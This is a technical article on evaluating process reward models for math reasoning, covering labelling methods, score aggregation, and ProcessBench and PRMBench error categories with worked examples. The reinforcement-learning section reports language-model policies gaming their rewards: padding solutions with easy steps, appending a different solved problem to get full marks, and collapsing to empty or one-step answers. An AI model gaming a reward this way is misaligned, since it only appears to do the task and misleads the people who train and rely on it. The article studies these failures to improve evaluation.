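# Fine-grained evaluation of process reward models: testing for redundant, unsound and incomplete reasoning steps

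## What a process reward model is and how its step scores are used

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution, usually one written by a large language model. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions and to train the language model. Nearly all of this work concerns mathematics, where a program can check a final answer.

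Most tests of PRMs measure only whether the scores separate correct steps from incorrect ones. Fine-grained evaluation measures which kinds of fault a PRM detects, such as a step that merely repeats an earlier one, a step whose conclusion does not follow, or a step that drops a condition. Song and colleagues built the benchmark PRMBench (2025) to measure detection of each kind separately.

### Steps, solutions and the models that score them

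In practice, a step is a stretch of text between line breaks. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their language model to start each step on a new line, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines. The amount of reasoning in a step can therefore vary from a single addition to a quarter of a proof.

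An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. Developers usually train it on solutions that a program has marked right or wrong by the final answer alone, which means that a solution with bad reasoning and a lucky answer goes into the training data as correct. A PRM instead estimates, for a problem $x$ with steps $s_1, \ldots, s_T$,

$$r_t = \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ is correct} \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_t).$$

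A critic model does a similar job without special training. It is a general language model prompted to judge the steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to act as a strict judge and answer each step with only a plus or a minus. The relative probability of the two symbols then gives a graded score.

A case from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, shows what PRM scores look like. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven, and the task includes finding the 13th term. (The seventh term must be 0, so the common difference is −3 and the answer is −18.) Here are four of the nine steps of a wrong solution, slightly shortened:

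| Step | Text | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the common difference be $d$. | 0.99 |
| 2 | The sum of the first six terms is $90 + 15d$. | 0.53 |
| 6 | Dividing by −6, we find $d = -2$. | 0.38 |
| 9 | The 13th term is $18 - 26 = -8$. | 0.38 |

Since 6 × 18 is 108, the first error is in step 2, where the score drops. An ORM gave this wrong solution 0.84, higher than the 0.73 it gave a correct solution that reached −18. This example is a hand-picked success for the process reward model.

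### Labels from people

A PRM learns from solutions with labelled steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022), an early comparison of step-level and answer-level feedback on grade-school word problems, found that both led to similar final-answer error rates. Uesato and colleagues cautioned against generalising from this result because in mathematics a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding right answers also largely rewards right steps.

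Lightman and colleagues moved to harder problems and collected far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. A positive label means that the step is correct and reasonable, and a negative one that it is incorrect or unreasonable. The paper defines the neutral label in two ways. The main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, appropriate and easy to verify, and a positive step must also make progress towards the solution.

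Under the second definition, a step that restates something already known is neutral. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when computing scores, after finding that the choice made little difference to picking right answers. A PRM used this way gives high scores to true but pointless steps by design. If a later test finds that it misses redundant steps, that is partly due to this scoring decision rather than a failure to learn.

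Two other features of PRM800K limit what a PRM can learn from it. For most of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the dataset contains little information about what follows a mistake. To get the most from each label, Lightman and colleagues also mostly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their best PRM at the time scored highly. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions end correctly, so few can show faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer.

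### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), Luo and colleagues said they automated annotation because expert annotation is hard to scale up. Wang and colleagues had already shown how to automate it with Monte Carlo estimation, which needs only problems with known answers. The method cuts a solution off after step $t$ and has a language model, the completer, write $N$ continuations from there. If $K$ of them reach the right answer, the soft label for the step is $K/N$. The hard label is 1 if $K \geq 1$ and 0 otherwise.

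The example problem is "find the smallest prime greater than 20", with $N = 8$ and invented counts. The first two rows are the opening steps of a solution, and the last two are alternative third steps.

| Step | Valid? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 = 3 × 7, so 21 is not prime. | yes | 8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 22 is even, so 22 is not prime. | yes | 8 | 1.0 | 1 |
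| 23 is odd, so 23 is prime. | no | 8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 23 = 3 × 7 + 2, so 23 is not prime. | no | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |

The third row is an invalid inference because 21 is also odd, as the solution has just shown. But its conclusion happens to be true, every continuation reaches 23, and the step gets a perfect label. In the fourth row, a single continuation corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer, which is enough for a hard label of 1. Sampling more continuations makes this mislabeling more likely. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a bad step, the step gets a hard label of 1 about 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight.

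A sound step can also be mislabeled. One trigonometry problem in Lightman and colleagues' paper is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, and their language model solved it in 0.1% of attempts. If a sound first step left that success rate about the same, there would be a 99% chance that all eight continuations failed, in which case the step would get a label of 0.

So the label measures the chance of success from that point, given whoever does the continuing. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained on such labels is really a value model, which is the reinforcement-learning term for a predictor of future success. The dependence on the completer also causes trouble of its own. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts. Write $q^{\pi_1}$ for the true chance of success under the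 model that made the labels and $q^{\pi_2}$ for the chance under the model now in use:

$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}).$$

The first bracket is ordinary prediction error. The second is positive whenever the labelling model was the stronger of the two, and it stays positive however well the PRM fits its labels. In a test where a small 2-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, the PRM's scores did run too high. Validity has no such second term, because whether "23 is odd" proves that 23 is prime does not depend on which model writes the next line.

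Wang and colleagues compared their hard labels with human judgement on 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Agreement was 86% with four continuations and lower with more, which they attributed to false positives. Zhang and colleagues labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation and once with a critic model. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and tested both on locating the first error in a solution. Averaged over four sets of problems, the critic's labels gave an F1 score (here the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions) of 46.5, against 40.1 for the Monte Carlo labels. Human labels from PRM800K did best, at 56.5 with under a third of the data, although that comparison is less clean because the solutions also differed. On GSM8K alone, the Monte Carlo labels scored 74.0 and the critic's 60.9, possibly because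 chance of success is a decent stand-in for validity when the problems are easy.

"Process reward" still has two meanings in 2026. Qiao and colleagues define it as the probability of eventually reaching the right answer, while Gadetsky and colleagues define it as the correctness of the step and mention the other meaning in a footnote.

### Combining step scores

Comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct, which strictly requires each score to be conditional on the earlier steps being correct. The common alternative is to use the lowest step score. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) justify this by arguing that a chain is correct only if all of its steps are, so the worst step determines whether the chain is correct.

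The product and the minimum can rank solutions differently. A solution with four steps at 0.90 has a product of 0.66 and a minimum of 0.90. A rival with steps at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70 has a product of 0.69 and a minimum of 0.70, so the product ranks the rival higher despite its doubtful third step. The product also penalises length. Five steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.77, and ten multiply to 0.60. Padding therefore lowers a solution's product even if the PRM gives the extra steps high scores, but it leaves the minimum unchanged unless an extra step scores below the existing minimum.

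The choice of rule has made little difference to picking right answers. Lightman and colleagues tried both rules, counting neutral steps as either positive or negative, and all four combinations scored between 77.4% and 78.2%. Gadetsky and colleagues use only the last step's score, which did marginally better than the product for their PRM. This rule accounts for an early mistake only if the PRM's score for the last step reflects it.

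### Choosing, searching and training

Best-of-N selection is the simplest use. A language model writes $N$ solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. A common baseline is majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer and needs no reward model.

A faulty step that the PRM misses can decide which solution is selected. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The problem asks for the chance that the two bags end up the same. The solution counts five favourable cases out of thirty, one per colour, and answers 1/6. But Bob now holds two balls of the colour he received, so there are ten favourable cases and the answer is 1/3. The PRM missed this error. Sampling more solutions gives more chances for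 one with a convincing error to get the highest score, and with a weak reward model this can outweigh the benefit of sampling more. Wang and colleagues saw accuracy fall as $N$ grew when they used 7-billion-parameter reward models. If the selected solution has a bad step but a right answer, checking the answer will not reveal the bad step. How well step-level accuracy predicts best-of-N results is a separate empirical question.

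Search uses the scores earlier, while the solution is still incomplete. In beam search, the language model proposes several next steps, the PRM scores the resulting partial solutions, and only the highest-scoring few are kept. Diverse verifier tree search runs several such searches independently to keep the candidates varied. Scoring errors can leave later steps built on a faulty one, or permanently discard a sound partial solution. There is a fair case for Monte Carlo labels here, because they estimate how likely each partial solution is to reach a correct answer, which helps in choosing which one to extend, although they don't establish whether its reasoning is valid.

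In reinforcement learning, the step scores are used to train the language model, now called the policy. It writes solutions, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wang and colleagues gave a reward after every step and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% using an ORM's single reward at the end. Errors that a PRM misses do the most damage in this use, because training changes what the model writes, whereas selection only picks among solutions it would have written anyway. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a PRM rewards plausible-looking steps over valid ones, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

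Most of the failures on record are cruder than that. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training runs in which 40% of the reward came from the average step score and 60% from a verdict on the solution. The reward and the number of steps both rose steadily. Padding a solution with easy steps raises its average score even if the bad steps remain. For example, three steps scored 0.9 and one scored 0.2 average 0.73, and adding six more steps at 0.9 raises the average to 0.83. In other runs, the policy failed to solve the problem it was given, appended a different problem with its solution, and received full marks.

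Gadetsky and colleagues saw the opposite drift, towards shorter answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on scores from a PRM that was itself trained on PRM800K's human labels. After about 30 iterations, the policy was writing empty or nearly empty answers, which that PRM scored highly. With their own PRM, trained without labels, the policy collapsed later, at around iteration 100, and in a subtler way. It wrote one sensible step and stopped. For |2n − 7| = 3, for example, it correctly set out the two cases but solved neither. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the training data did not reliably prevent collapse for this policy with either PRM.

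## Deciding what counts as a wrong step

Before grading a PRM's scores, an evaluator must decide which steps count as faulty. The most common rule is to identify only the first mistake in each solution. This rule is simple, but it leaves out some faults and doesn't distinguish between the rest.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and experts marked the earliest step with an error in each solution, if there is one. For a solution with steps $s_0, \ldots, s_{n-1}$, a model under test must output an index $i \in \{-1, 0, \ldots, n-1\}$ that matches the experts' label, where −1 means "no error".

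One ProcessBench problem is to find the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which cos $n$° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, to turn 208° into −28°. The experts marked this step as the first error. The next step correctly replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, but the final answer is wrong (it should be 152). ProcessBench doesn't label that step or any later one.

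Zheng and colleagues treated four types of fault as errors: wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. They didn't ask the experts to record the type of each error because they considered this intractable, so the results can't be broken down by type.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but still hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Lightman and colleagues had withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one approach. Three annotators judged each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30% of the solutions.

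With $a$ for accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ for accuracy on flawless ones, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A model that labels every solution flawless has $a = 0$ and scores 0. A model that correctly labels 90% of flawless solutions but only 30% of flawed ones scores 45, below the plain average of 60.

The table gives some results for the four sets of problems, which range from grade-school level (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Skywork-PRM-7B was the best PRM that other groups had released. The next column gives results for a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels. o1-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model that they prompted as a critic.

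| Problem set | Right answers with a faulty step | First three annotators agreed (flawed solutions) | F1, Skywork-PRM-7B | F1, PRM trained on PRM800K | F1, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 70.8 | 68.2 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 53.6 | 62.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 22.9 | 50.7 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 21.0 | 44.3 | 82.4 |

Every model did worse on harder problems, and the released PRMs' scores dropped the most. Skywork-PRM-7B averaged 42.1. GPT-4o, a general model prompted as a critic, averaged 61.9, more than any of the PRMs. These models are now old, but *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the same rule, with the same task and F1. It takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error.

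Among solutions with a right final answer, only 7 of 200 on GSM8K contained a faulty step, compared with 259 of 500 on Omni-MATH. The exact shares depend on how strictly the annotators treated missing justifications and on which solutions were dropped because the annotators disagreed. But the share rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, so a right answer to a hard problem is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

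### What one label leaves out

A first-error label records that a solution with a right answer has a bad step, but there is much it can't record. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions, had GPT-4o introduce specified types of faults, and labelled every step. Several of their examples show what first-error labels leave out.

One solution converts a million lire into dollars, given that 1,200 lire are worth $1.50. It calculates 1.50/1200 = 0.00125, and GPT-4o added one step that repeats this division and another that repeats the final multiplication. Both added steps are true, but PRMBench labels them negative because they are redundant. Under the first-error rule, the solution contains no errors. A PRM that gave the repeated division a low score would therefore pass PRMBench's test but fail ProcessBench's.

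Circular reasoning is harder to place. Given $x^2 - x - 1 = 0$, one problem asks for the value of $x^3 - 2x + 1$, which is 2. The altered solution assumes that the value is 2, substitutes $x^2 = x + 1$, and announces that simplifying confirms the assumption. Every equation in it is true and so is the answer. If the fault is anywhere, it is in the use of the conclusion as a premise. Even that is arguable, because anyone who carries out the simplification gets

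$$x(x+1) - 2x + 1 = x^2 - x + 1 = 2$$

without using the assumption at all. A ProcessBench annotator could reasonably call the step an unwarranted assumption or let it pass, and the resulting label would not reveal which question the annotator had answered.

Some solutions go wrong by leaving out a condition. In another PRMBench example, a solution to $(\sqrt{x-3})^2 = 5$ rewrites the equation as $|x-3| = 5$ and finds 8 and −2. But −2 would require the square root of a negative number, so only 8 is a solution. The omission produces a false statement, which a first-error label can mark. Other omissions leave every line true. For example, someone solving $x^2 = 2x$ might divide by $x$ and correctly report that $x = 2$ is a solution, but miss $x = 0$. The label has to go on the division or on the last line, and in either place it looks the same as a label for a miscalculation.

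The loss matters most when an evaluator averages over many steps. Suppose a test set contains 60 miscalculations and 40 omitted conditions. One PRM catches all the miscalculations and none of the omissions, and another catches 36 miscalculations and 24 omissions. Both catch 60 of the 100 faults, so a single detection rate doesn't show that the first PRM misses every omission.

Labels for each type of fault, such as PRMBench's nine, are meant to solve this problem, but they do so only if each step has the fault it is labelled with.

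### A right answer by way of a detour

One of PRMBench's own showcase examples is a good test of that condition. The problem is to compute

$$x = \left(1+\cos\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{3\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{5\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{7\pi}{8}\right).$$

The first six steps correctly reduce this to $\sin^2\frac{\pi}{8}\,\sin^2\frac{3\pi}{8}$. One more line would finish the solution, since $\sin\frac{3\pi}{8} = \cos\frac{\pi}{8}$ makes the product $\left(\frac12\sin\frac{\pi}{4}\right)^2 = \frac18$. Instead, the solution uses a formula for the sum of two sines, gets the sum wrong, includes a remark that the sum doesn't help, and gives $x = \frac18$ without deriving it.

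The table shows step 4 and all steps from 8 on, in shortened form. Song and colleagues label steps 8 to 15 negative and the rest positive. The two PRMs, ReasonEval-7B and Math-Shepherd-7B, score steps from 0 to 100. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both prompted as critics, also give negative scores.

| Step | Text | Mathematical status | Label | ReasonEval | Math-Shepherd | GPT-4o | Gemini |
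|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The last two factors become $1-\cos\frac{\pi}{8}$ and $1-\cos\frac{3\pi}{8}$. | true | positive | 20.5 | 76.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | We can use the formula for the sum of sines. | unhelpful plan | negative | 73.6 | 74.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | $\sin a + \sin b = 2\sin\frac{a+b}{2}\cos\frac{a-b}{2}$ | true, irrelevant | negative | 79.1 | 78.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | The formula with $a = \frac{\pi}{8}$, $b = \frac{3\pi}{8}$ | true, irrelevant | negative | 67.4 | 78.0 | 0 | 0 |
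| 11 | This equals $2\sin\frac{\pi/2}{2}\cos\left(-\frac{\pi/4}{2}\right)$. | true, irrelevant | negative | 68.1 | 72.1 | 0 | 100 |
| 12 | This equals $2\cdot 1\cdot\frac{\sqrt2}{2}$. | false | negative | 49.2 | 73.8 | 0 | 100 |
| 13 | This equals $\sqrt2$. | false, but follows from step 12 | negative | 35.1 | 73.8 | 0 | 100 |
| 14 | This doesn't help us compute the product. | true | negative | 72.5 | 64.3 | −50 | 100 |
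| 15 | So the product is unchanged and $x = \frac18$. | true, but not derived | negative | 6.3 | 35.8 | 0 | −100 |
| 16 | So the mistake didn't change $x$. | true | positive | 22.6 | 43.5 | −100 | −100 |

The formula in step 9 is a standard identity, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The mistake is in step 12, which uses the sine of π/2 and the cosine of π/4 instead of the sine of π/4 and the cosine of π/8. The true sum is about 1.307, whereas √2 is about 1.414.

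Song and colleagues present the case as counterfactual, which they define as contradicting established truth, but only steps 12 and 13 do this. Steps 9 to 11 are true and could be deleted without harming the solution, which is close to their definition of redundancy. They also place the fault in steps 8 to 13 in their explanation, but their negative labels continue to step 15 and include step 14, which correctly states that the detour was useless.

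This changes the result. Song and colleagues treat the example as a near-success for GPT-4o, apart from its low confidence, and as a failure for the other models. Their accuracy figures match a cut-off of 50 for the two PRMs and a cut-off for GPT-4o and Gemini that accepts only steps scored above 0. With the same cut-offs, one can regrade the models, labelling only the false or unsupported steps (12, 13 and 15) as negative.

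| Model | Accuracy, PRMBench's labels | Accuracy, false or unsupported steps only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 56.2% | 87.5% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 50.0% | 81.2% |

Under the new labels, GPT-4o drops from first place to last. It still catches all three bad steps, but it also wrongly rejects six others, while ReasonEval-7B catches the same three and wrongly rejects only two. Math-Shepherd-7B improves to 81.2%, but a model that accepted every step would get the same score. One solution can't show which model is better, but it does show that the ranking can depend on whether false steps and irrelevant steps share a label.

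First-error grading wouldn't resolve this either, because the results depend on which step is the first error. If it is step 8, GPT-4o and Gemini pass and the two PRMs fail. If it is step 12, all four fail, and ReasonEval-7B fails because it wrongly flagged step 4.

### The case for stopping at the first error

The main argument for the first-error rule is that later steps have no clear status. Jia and colleagues call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. After such a step, they argue, later ones inherit the error and their individual correctness is "ill-defined". They therefore label prefixes, meaning the solution up to a given point, instead of single steps. The label $y_t$ is 1 if the first $t$ steps contain an error and 0 otherwise, so

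$$y_{t+1} \geq y_t.$$

Once the label becomes 1, it stays 1, so the only information in the sequence is the position of the first error. In the cosine example, the first error is at step 12, so every prefix that ends at step 12 or later has the label 1.

Both Jia and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues cite Lightman and colleagues for the point about later steps, but Lightman and colleagues give more practical reasons for stopping at the first error. They wanted a fair comparison with outcome supervision, and labels after the first error would have given the PRM an even greater information advantage. Stopping there also limited the labelling work. Without an easily checked answer, a person can only judge a solution by looking for its first mistake, so marking where it is takes little extra work.

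"Ill-defined" is too strong a term for labels after the first error, because an evaluator can record truth and validity separately. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that has $x = 2$ when the correct value is $x = 3$. If the next line is $x^2 = 4$, that line is false but follows from the one before. Up to the first error, a step that follows from earlier steps is also true, so one label can cover both properties. After it, a step can have one property without the other, as in step 13 of the cosine solution. Recording both takes two judgements per step, whereas the first-error rule needs at most one.

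The rule ignores every step after the first error, so a PRM could score those steps at random without losing points. The number of ignored steps depends on where the first error occurs, and in ProcessBench it tends to come early. In the two olympiad-level sets, flawed solutions have almost nine steps on average, and a large share of the first errors fall between the second and sixth.

Self-correction also makes it harder to decide which steps are wrong. Jia and colleagues limit their main analysis to solutions that never go back and fix a mistake, and handle backtracking by a conversion in an appendix. Reasoning models often backtrack, though. If every step after an error is labelled wrong, a solution that later fixes the error gets the same labels as one that doesn't.

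The better argument for the rule is that people can agree more easily on whether a step is false than on whether it is redundant. Anyone with a calculator can establish that step 12 is false, but whether a step is redundant depends on what the reader needs. The lire solution also states that the final answer has been reached and then gives the answer again, but Song and colleagues' explanation names only the two repeated calculations as redundant. In another of their examples, a solution about the price of pencils substitutes its answer back into both original equations, and all its steps count as correct. The distinction is defensible, since substitution can expose a mistake that a repeated multiplication may repeat. But an annotator has to think about it, and two annotators may well disagree.

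There is little direct evidence on how well people agree about what counts as a wrong step. Song and colleagues had three volunteers judge 50 solutions of each type. On PRMBench's summary score, the volunteers averaged 81.0 for redundant and circular steps and 84.3 for the group that includes false and contradictory ones. Each volunteer handled only three of the nine types, so the three-point gap could easily come from differences between the volunteers. People also disagree about errors, and Zheng and colleagues discarded 30% of solutions for that reason.

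### Matching the rule to the use

The first-error rule is usually good enough for choosing among finished solutions. If solutions are ranked by their lowest step score, a PRM only has to give a low score to some step in each flawed solution, even if it isn't the step with the error, and to no step in a sound one. The same applies to filtering solutions with right answers to keep those with sound reasoning, where a few redundant lines do little harm.

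The location of a wrong step matters more in search. The sooner a PRM gives a low score to a solution that has gone wrong, the less computation goes into extending it, and once the search has dropped a partial solution, it doesn't matter how the PRM would have scored the rest. Irrelevant detours are still a problem because they use up steps without bringing the answer closer. In a search, the plan in step 8 of the cosine solution would deserve a low score even though the solution contains no false statement yet.

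Labels that mark only the first error are not enough to evaluate a PRM used for reinforcement learning. When the policy gets a reward for each step, the PRM also scores the steps after a mistake, and ProcessBench does not check those scores. ProcessBench also cannot detect a PRM that overvalues padding. The easy extra steps that raised the average score in the *ScalePRM* training runs could all be true, and a PRM could score every one of them highly without losing points on a first-error test. An evaluator should therefore label whether a step contributes anything separately from whether it is false. If training penalizes false steps and unhelpful steps equally, the policy may learn to leave out useful checks along with the padding.

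Finally, improving a PRM requires knowing which kinds of error it misses. Training it on more examples of bad arithmetic is unlikely to help it detect a missing condition.

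## Choosing the error types: simplicity, soundness and sensitivity

A list of error types helps diagnose a PRM only if people can tell the types apart. Song and colleagues divide PRMBench into nine categories in three groups. They name each category after the ability it tests, so the "non-redundancy" category contains redundant steps and the "confidence invariance" category contains overconfident ones.

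| Group | Category | What makes a step faulty | Solutions | Faulty steps per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | The solution is still correct without it. | 758 | 2.0 |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | It leads the reasoning back to an earlier step. | 758 | 2.8 |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | It contradicts established truth. | 757 | 2.8 |
| Soundness | Step consistency | It conflicts with another step. | 758 | 1.6 |
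| Soundness | Domain consistency | It uses a rule that holds elsewhere but not here. | 757 | 1.8 |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | It is false and stated with unwarranted certainty. | 757 | 1.7 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | It lacks a necessary condition or premise. | 756 | 2.5 |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | It looks correct but contains a subtle inaccuracy. | 750 | 2.3 |
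| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | Nothing does, because every step is correct. | 165 | 0 |

In the first eight categories, each solution is labelled with the error GPT-4o was told to introduce, but some of the published examples contain a different error.

### Simplicity

A step is redundant if the solution is still correct without it. In Song and colleagues' notation, a correct inference A → B becomes A → C → B, where C is one or more unnecessary steps. The lire solution, in which GPT-4o repeated a division and a multiplication, fits this definition well because the answer depends on neither repeat. The solution would also be correct if we deleted the original division and kept the repeat, so the definition only establishes that one of the two is unnecessary. Labelling the later one redundant is a sensible convention, because a PRM processes the earlier one first.

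A bigger problem is that the solutions contained unnecessary steps before GPT-4o altered them. One example in its instructions evaluates $x^3 - 2x + 1$, given that $x^2 - x - 1 = 0$. Steps 2 to 4 solve for $x$ with the quadratic formula, but the later steps get the answer by replacing $x^2$ with $x + 1$ and never use the roots. The only step listed as faulty is an added one that derives $x^2 = x + 1$ again. A PRM that flagged steps 2 to 4 would therefore be marked wrong, even though flagging them is correct under the definition.

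Even the lire solution is labelled inconsistently. Its last two lines are "That's the final answer" and a restatement of the answer. Song and colleagues fault neither line in their explanation. The instructions for GPT-4o list "That's the final answer" as a faulty step, but not the restatement. The instructions for critic models include a sample answer that scores both lines for redundancy, on a scale from −1 (critical) to +1 (completely redundant). The restatement gets +1 and "That's the final answer" gets 0.5.

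Song and colleagues treat circular logic as a special form of redundancy. The paper's definition gives the pattern as A → C → A → B, but the instructions for annotators give it as S → A → B → S. These are quite different faults. The loop in the first pattern is a detour, and cutting it out leaves a sound inference from A to B. The second pattern contains no proof if S is the claim to be proved.

The published example, which assumes that $x^3 - 2x + 1 = 2$ in order to confirm it, has the worse fault. Removing the circular steps would leave the two values of $x$ but no answer to the question, so the steps aren't redundant by Song and colleagues' own definition. Changing the assumed value exposes the circularity. The argument would look just as good if it read "assume that $x^3 - 2x + 1 = 5$; then $x(x+1) - 2x + 1 = 5$; simplifying confirms the assumption". Only doing the simplification would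 show that the value is 2, and the solution omits that step.

Circular reasoning leaves its conclusion unsupported, so it belongs under soundness. Keeping it under simplicity makes the simplicity average combine scores for harmless repetition with scores for missing proofs.

### Soundness

A step fails empirical soundness if it is counterfactual, meaning that it contradicts an established ground truth, $G$. In Song and colleagues' example, the lire solution reaches $1,250 and then adds a 10% transaction fee, which gives 1250 + 0.10 × 1250 = 1375. The arithmetic is correct. The fee doesn't contradict any fact about the world either, since banks do charge for changing money, so $G$ has to include the problem's own terms. The problem asks only for the equivalent at the given exchange rate, which leaves no room for a fee. (A real 10% fee would reduce the sum to $1,125 anyway.)

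The paper's appendix broadens the definition of a counterfactual step to include outdated theories, mistaken assumptions and omitted constraints. This makes the category a catch-all, and omitted constraints are hard to distinguish from the missing conditions covered by sensitivity.

Step consistency covers contradictions within a solution. Formally, steps $S_i$ and $S_j$ with $i \neq j$ contradict each other if $S_i \perp S_j$. The example returns to the problem with $x^2 - x - 1 = 0$. The solution first states that $x^2 = x + 1$ and later substitutes $x^2 = x - 1$, so that

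$$(x - 1 + x) - 2x + 1 = 0$$

instead of 2. The contradiction is real, although the example would be an easy one for a critic model, because the faulty step begins with the words "Incorrectly substitute".

Contradiction is symmetric, so the definition alone can't determine which of the two steps to label negative. In this case, the problem's equation determines which. The definition also has no exemption for deliberate contradictions. A proof by contradiction makes an assumption to derive two incompatible statements, and both are legitimate steps. Similarly, a correct solution among Song and colleagues' examples refutes a claim by deriving cos r* = 0 and sin r* = 2/π, which cannot both be true. An evaluator who applied $S_i \perp S_j$ literally would mark those steps as faulty.

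In a domain consistency error, the faulty step uses a statement or theory that is valid in other cases but not in this one. The example given is the "property of cubic roots" that $x^3 = \sqrt[3]{x}$, which Song and colleagues' explanation calls valid for "root-based equations". There is no such property, so GPT-4o did not take the rule from another case where it is valid. For real numbers, cubing both sides gives $x^9 = x$, which is true only if $x$ is −1, 0 or 1. One of the roots in this problem is about 1.618, whose cube is about 4.236 and whose cube root is about 1.174. The explanation also overlooks a second mistake in the last step, which turns $\sqrt[3]{x} - 2x + 1$ into $\sqrt[3]{x} - x + 1$ without any reason for the missing $x$.

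Confidence invariance tests whether a PRM catches a false statement made with high confidence. In the lire example, after reaching the right answer, the solution includes a step stating that a closer look at 0.00125 × 1,000,000 gives 12,500, so the earlier calculation must have been a mistake. The earlier calculation was correct, because the product is 1,250.

The name suggests that a confident tone should not change a PRM's verdict. Testing that would take two versions of the same false step, one confident and one plain, with everything else unchanged. PRMBench's category contains only the confident versions. If a PRM misses many of them, the cause might be the tone, the mistake itself or its position in the solution. Position differs considerably between categories. In the overconfident solutions, which average 14.2 steps, the first faulty step comes at step 11.4 on average. In the circular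 ones, which average 10.3 steps, it comes at step 4.9.

### Sensitivity

Prerequisite sensitivity covers missing premises, assumptions and conditions. Song and colleagues give the example of a solution that rewrites $(\sqrt{x-3})^2 = 5$ as $|x-3| = 5$ and so wrongly accepts −2 as well as 8. The absolute value would be right if the squaring came first, as in $\sqrt{(x-3)^2}$. Here the root comes first, so the equation becomes $x - 3 = 5$ with the condition $x \geq 3$. Even if complex numbers are allowed, −2 is not a solution, because the square of $\sqrt{-5}$ is −5.

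GPT-4o produced this fault mainly by changing the question. The original problem was $|x-3| = 5$, for which 8 and −2 are both correct, and most of the original solution is unchanged. Song and colleagues' definition allows for this but does not distinguish two situations that an evaluator might want to separate. In one, the problem leaves out information, and a good solver would consider cases. In the other, the solution ignores a condition the problem does contain, as this one does.

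Deception resistance has the most interesting example. The problem asks for a proof that, for a vector function $\mathbf{F}$ of one variable and any $r_1 < r_2$, some point $r^*$ between them satisfies

$$\mathbf{F}(r_1) - \mathbf{F}(r_2) = (r_1 - r_2)\,\mathbf{F}'(r^*).$$

For ordinary differentiable functions, this is the mean value theorem. A car that averages 60 km/h must at some moment be travelling at exactly 60. The statement is false for vectors, because the theorem gives a suitable point for each component separately and those points can differ. The original solution correctly refutes it with $\mathbf{F}(r) = (\sin r, \cos r, r)$ between 0 and π. This function describes a point moving along a helix at a constant speed of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Its average velocity is $(0, -2/\pi, 1)$, which has length 1.19, so its velocity can't equal the average at any moment.

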